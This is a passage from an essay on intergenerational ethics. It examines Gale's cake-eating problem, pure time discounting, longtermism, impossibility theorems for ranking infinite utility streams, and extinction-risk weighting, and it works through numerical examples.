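Fear that the others will eat the cake thus has the same effect as impatience. With A = ¼, half of anything a player saves is gone by its next turn, as if the player discounted with β = ½. A lone planner with that β would eat exactly the same shares, three quarters of the cake in the first period and three quarters of the remainder in the next. After ten periods, less than a millionth of the cake is left, although no player gives the future less weight than the present.

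The equilibrium depends on the number of players and on the curvature of utility. Mitra and Sorger show that if players do not discount and always take a fixed fraction, an equilibrium requires η to be below (m − 1)/m, where m is now the number of players. Two players with square-root utility do not meet this condition because their η equals the bound, and the corresponding equation reduces to A² = 0. With four such players, each takes two ninths, and together they eat 89 per cent of the cake in the first period, compared with 75 per cent for three players.

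Each of the three players gets a total utility of √A/(1 − √(1 − 3A)), which is 1 when A is a quarter and about 21 when A is a thousandth. But no player can rely on the others to take so little, and each would gain by taking more while the others held back.

Mitra and Sorger suggest that if their result holds more widely, environmental debates could drop discounting and treat all generations alike. In their game, though, equal treatment means only that each player weights all generations equally in their own sum. When two players both discount and differ only in patience, the more patient one gets less of the cake at every date, because the other takes a larger fraction of what remains.

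## Is the problem a reason to give future people less weight?

Longtermism is roughly the view that what we do today matters mainly because of its effects on the far future. In *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023) trace its most straightforward defence to three assumptions: the value of an outcome is a sum over the people in it, everyone counts equally in that sum whenever they live, and a small chance of a large benefit is worth its expected value. On these assumptions, the interests of future people dominate the sum because they could vastly outnumber us.

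With pure time preference, they may not. At a rate of 1 per cent a year, as Russell (2022), in *Problems for Impartiality*, works out, harming 99 people today is worse than doing the same harm to two million people in a thousand years. Anyone who could show that equal weight is untenable would therefore remove longtermism's most direct support. The cake seems to provide such an argument:

1. If an ethical theory is sound, there is always a best plan under it.
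2. If all generations count equally, no plan for the cake is best.
3. So a sound theory does not count all generations equally.

Philosophers who write about longtermism rarely mention Gale's cake, and they encounter the argument mostly through economics. HET Website's *Intertemporal Social Welfare Functions* presents discounting as Koopmans's way of making all infinite paths comparable, so that economists could find an optimum. According to *Infinite Ethics and the Social Discount Rate* (2025), an Edinburgh undergraduate dissertation by Sam Enright, Ramsey's view was prominent among economists until about 1965. They then almost entirely abandoned it, partly because models without discounting gave no well-defined results. Economists now commonly set δ at around 2 per cent, while philosophers almost unanimously favour zero.

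*Optimal Population in a Finite Horizon* (2016) presents a problem close to Gale's. A finite number of generations with logarithmic utility live off a stock of capital, and all count equally. As the number of generations grows, each one's consumption approaches zero, which supposedly shows that equity over an infinite future would make all generations "equally non-existent". But, as with the cake, zero consumption for everyone is the worst plan when the generations never end, and a planner who counts everyone equally has every reason to avoid it.

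### Does there have to be a best plan?

A ranking can be sound and still have no highest item. "Larger than" is a sound ranking of the whole numbers, even though there is no largest one. Similarly, even though no cake plan is best, a planner who counts all generations equally can say which of two plans is better in many cases, including every case where the plans differ by an equalising transfer.

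Tarsney and Wilkinson treat longtermism as a claim about which actions are better, and leave open what people ought to do. That claim only requires comparing the available actions. The lack of a best plan becomes a problem only if the planner must always choose the best one, because then every choice is wrong. The planner still has to choose something, since putting off the decision forever leaves the cake uneaten.

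How serious the problem is depends on the utility function. If u(c) = c/(1 + c), the planner can get as close as they like to the ceiling on total utility, so we could permit any plan that comes close enough.

With square-root utility, for any plan there is another that is better by a thousand, a million or any other amount. Suppose the planner takes half of some generation's share and spreads it evenly over N much later generations who would otherwise get next to nothing. The loss is fixed, but the gain grows roughly in proportion to √N. The planner could instead aim for a fixed total utility, such as the 1,000 that equal division among a million generations provides, but that target would be arbitrary, since equal division among four million generations would provide 2,000.

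Discounting does not always remove this difficulty either. In Gale's example of the miser, u(c) = c and savings double every period. For a planner with a discount factor β of 0.9, saving a share for one more period is worth 1.8 times as much as consuming it now, so the planner always prefers to wait another period. Waiting stops being better only if β is one half or less. If the lack of a best plan refutes equal weight, it also refutes a discount factor of 0.9, and the weight we give future people would have to depend on the rate of return on savings.

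Donors face the same problem, which effective altruists call the *philanthropist's paradox*. Suppose a donation would do 100 units of good today, but the money doubles every 50 years if the donor invests it. In 200 years it would do 1,600 units of good. Giving later always does more good than giving now, but a donor who always waits never does any good. Doubling every 50 years is a return of about 1.4 per cent a year, so a donor with a pure time preference of 1 per cent would also wait forever.

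In practice, the fund might grow large enough to solve every problem the donor cares about, or the last people who could benefit might already be alive. Either would be a reason to stop waiting, but the pure form of the paradox excludes both. The donor is also worse off than the cake planner in one respect, because the planner decides once and can settle on any plan that feeds people, while the donor has to decide again every year, and waiting another year is always better. To do any good, the donor must commit to a date in advance or give when waiting would still have been better.

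### The impossibility theorems

A separate argument for discounting concerns whether we can rank infinite utility streams at all. *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti, 2020) reviews the main results, which apply to rankings that are transitive, compare every pair of streams, and satisfy strong Pareto and finite anonymity.

- Peter Diamond proved in 1965 that if utilities can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, no such ranking is continuous, so arbitrarily small changes in everyone's utility can overturn a verdict.
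- Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no one can represent such a ranking by giving better streams higher real numbers, even if there are only two possible levels of utility.
- William Zame proved in 2007 that anyone who could describe such a ranking explicitly could also describe a non-measurable set, a kind of object that mathematicians can obtain only with the axiom of choice or something like it.
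- Luc Lauwers reached the same conclusion in 2010 by way of non-Ramsey sets, which are equally impossible to write down.

Lars-Gunnar Svensson showed in 1980 that such rankings exist, but his proof uses the axiom of choice and does not construct one that a policymaker could use.

A counting argument shows why real numbers are not enough. The fractions between 0 and 1 can be listed in a sequence, so each generation can be assigned one. Each real number r between 0 and 1 then defines a utility stream in which generations whose fractions are below r have utility 1 and the rest have 0. If one of the zeros is raised to 1, strong Pareto requires the new stream to have a higher value, which leaves a gap between the two values. A larger r gives infinitely many more generations a utility of 1, so by finite anonymity and strong Pareto its gap lies entirely above the gap for the smaller r. The gaps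 therefore don't overlap, and each contains a different fraction. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so the gaps cannot all exist.

A discounted sum avoids these theorems by violating finite anonymity, as it ranks the stream 1, 0, 0, … above 0, 1, 0, …. We can also avoid them by leaving some pairs of streams unranked, as the overtaking criterion does, but this may be a serious drawback. Askell (2018), in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, argues that if we rank worlds by how well off their people are, without relying on the people's order in time, most infinite worlds are incomparable.

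The cake problem has no best plan whether or not we require a complete ranking or numerical values, because the proof uses neither. The theorems don't stop us from choosing from a short list of streams if we can compare all the streams on it. So someone who discounts because of the theorems needs a different defence from someone who discounts because of the cake problem.

### Keeping equal weight in an infinite world

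Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit argued in 1992 that distance in time matters only because it goes along with other things that matter. The same is true of distance in space, but they point out that no one would care less about remote effects "at some rate of n percent per yard" (quoted in *Infinite Ethics and the Social Discount Rate*). If later people will be richer, or may never live, we should take account of those facts directly. Neither is true of the generations in Gale's problem.

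Enright replies that this objection assumes order cannot matter morally, but that in infinite worlds it must. Rearranging infinitely many utilities can change which of two worlds is better, so he concludes that consequentialists must discount over something, though not necessarily time. He does not sound fully committed to this view. On his page about the dissertation, *My Dissertation*, he calls it "extremely unpopular" and asks whether he really believes it. His reply also proves less than he needs, because strong Pareto conflicts with treating all *infinite* rearrangements as equally good but is compatible with finite anonymity. Discounting violates even finite anonymity, since it matters which of two neighbouring generations gets a benefit.

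Ord objects that it would be "rash" to change our values in finite cases because we fear they will not work in infinite ones. For example, equal division is best when the cake is shared among a hundred generations, but a planner who had adopted β = 0.99 to deal with the infinite case would give the first generation 2.3 per cent of the cake and the last 0.3 per cent. Ord says that choices among infinitely many options need some solution other than his hyperreal values, and dividing the cake among infinitely many generations is such a choice.

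Tarsney and Wilkinson defend longtermism by comparing outcomes one person at a time. They note that nearly all proposals for infinite worlds satisfy a principle they call *Sum of Differences*. Like Goodman and Lederman's ranking, this principle compares two outcomes by adding up the differences in each person's well-being, and it ranks them only if the order of adding doesn't affect the result. Suppose one outcome gives people 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, … and another gives them 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, …. The differences are −1, 1 and 1, followed by zeros, so the first outcome is better by 1 although both totals are infinite.

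It follows that when our actions affect only a finite part of an infinite world, we can ignore the rest, and the usual case for longtermism still holds. Tarsney and Wilkinson concede that actions with infinite predictable effects raise unsolved problems. The principle also makes every equalising transfer an improvement, so a longtermist who relies on it has to accept that no cake plan is best. This position is consistent, because we can compare two policies even if no policy is best.

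### The case for discounting

Russell's example is a stronger case against impartiality than the cake problem. In it, a dangerous material threatens two planets, and the longer it takes to decay, the more generations will suffer. There is a 1/3 chance that the first generation suffers on both planets, a 2/9 chance that only the next two do, a 4/27 chance that only the next four do, and so on. Burying the material would spare one planet, chosen at random, but on the other it would delay the harm and double the number of generations that suffer.

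Burying it doesn't change how many people suffer. If one generation would have suffered on two planets, two generations now suffer on one. Yet each person's own risk falls, whatever their generation. The first generation is now safe, the risk for the next two falls from 2/9 to 1/6, and the risk for the four after them falls from 4/27 to 1/9.

If everyone counts equally, burying the material is sure to turn out exactly as well as leaving it, so burying it seems no better. But burying it also gives everyone a better prospect, so it seems better. We have to give up impartiality or one of the two principles behind these judgements. Hong and Russell's *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation* (2024) shows that the two principles conflict under many theories besides utilitarianism.

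Russell's example also challenges Tarsney and Wilkinson's strategy. If planners on the two planets decide separately, burying the material lowers the chance of every bad outcome on each planet, but when both bury it, just as many people suffer as when neither does. An impartial planner may therefore have to know what happens on a planet they cannot affect before deciding what is best on their own. A planner who discounts avoids these conflicts and gives up only one of the principles Russell considers, impartiality. Russell thinks this option deserves serious attention, but he is unsure whether impartiality is false.

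But the discount rate can be extremely small. At Russell's example of 0.0000001 per cent a year, someone a million years from now counts for 99.9 per cent as much as someone today. He accepts that longtermism could still hold at such a rate. The cake problem also has a solution for any β below 1, so neither argument supports the 2 per cent that economists use.

A best plan can exist even if the weights do not fall steadily with time. Let generation t have weight w_t. With square-root utility, the best shares are proportional to w_t², so a best plan exists if and only if the squares of the weights have a finite sum. The planner could give the greatest weight to the five-hundredth generation and still have a best plan, as long as the weights eventually approach zero fast enough.

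Some philosophers favour people nearer in time for reasons that have nothing to do with infinity. In *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, Lloyd (2021) asks whether someone who can stop only one of two missiles should save 5,000 people five days from now or 6,000 seventy years from now. Many people he has asked would save the 5,000. He compares this preference with the stronger duties that many philosophers think we have to our families and friends. Lloyd also cites a 2003 survey by Shane Frederick, whose median respondent considered saving 324 lives in a century as good as saving 100 this year. That implies an annual discount rate of about 1.2 per cent, though 64 per cent of respondents also said that a death next year and a death in a century were equally bad.

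Lloyd argues that discounting is plausible only if the weight of distant people levels off above zero. The squares of such weights have an infinite sum, so his planner has no best plan for the cake. In *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, Mogensen also appeals to our closer ties to people nearer in time. He discusses Parfit's objection that such ties would justify only a declining discount rate. We can accept or reject these reasons without settling anything about the cake.

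### When the line may end

A planner can also weight later generations less because they may never live, which is the reasoning behind Stern's δ. Suppose the line of generations has a constant *hazard rate* h, a chance of ending in each period that the planner can't affect. Generation t then lives with probability (1 − h)^(t − 1). A planner who maximizes expected total utility therefore chooses the same plan as one who discounts utility by a factor of β = 1 − h per generation, but still counts every generation fully if it lives. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* defends positive discount rates on similar grounds. Russell warns that if the probabilities already include this uncertainty, it shouldn't also lower the value of the outcomes.

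We may not know the hazard rate, though. If every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the chance that generation t lives is the average of (1 − h)^(t − 1) over those values, which is exactly 1/t. The expected number of generations is then

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …

which is infinite, although the line is certain to end. Ord notes that uncertainty about a constant hazard rate has this effect even when all the possible rates are low. Surviving is evidence that the rate is low, so the effective discount rate falls over time. The second generation is half as likely to live as the first, but generation 101 is only 1 per cent less likely to live than generation 100.

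With square-root utility, there is still a best plan. The weights are 1/t, so the shares are proportional to 1/t², which has a finite sum. The first generation gets 61 per cent of the cake, the second 15 per cent, the third 7 per cent and the tenth 0.6 per cent. Later generations have no reason to revise the plan. Once generation 10 is alive, the chance that generation t will follow is 10/t, so the best shares of what is left are still proportional to 1/t². Ramsey's worry about changing discount rates does not apply here, because the planner expected from the start to learn from survival.

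Much of the inequality in this plan comes from assuming that the line could easily end at once. The second generation has an even chance of never living, and cake saved for people who never live is wasted. If the hazard rate is instead equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 per cent, the first generation gets only 0.7 per cent of the cake, and generation 100 gets about 40 per cent as much as the first. Under the original odds, though, a tenth generation that does live gets a hundredth of the first generation's share, and the only justification is that it was unlikely to live.

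A planner who finds this unfair might use a more curved utility function, which makes equal shares more valuable. But with odds of 1/t and logarithmic utility, the best shares would have to be proportional to 1/t, and these have an infinite sum, so no plan is best. With the same odds and a constant η, there is a best plan only if η is below 1, which means the planner must tolerate a good deal of inequality.

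Even with square-root utility, there is no best plan if there is any chance that the line of generations never ends. Suppose that chance is one in a million. Every generation then has a weight of at least a millionth, so the squares of the weights have an infinite sum and the planner again has no best plan. Extinction risk can therefore replace pure time preference only if the planner is certain that the line will end.
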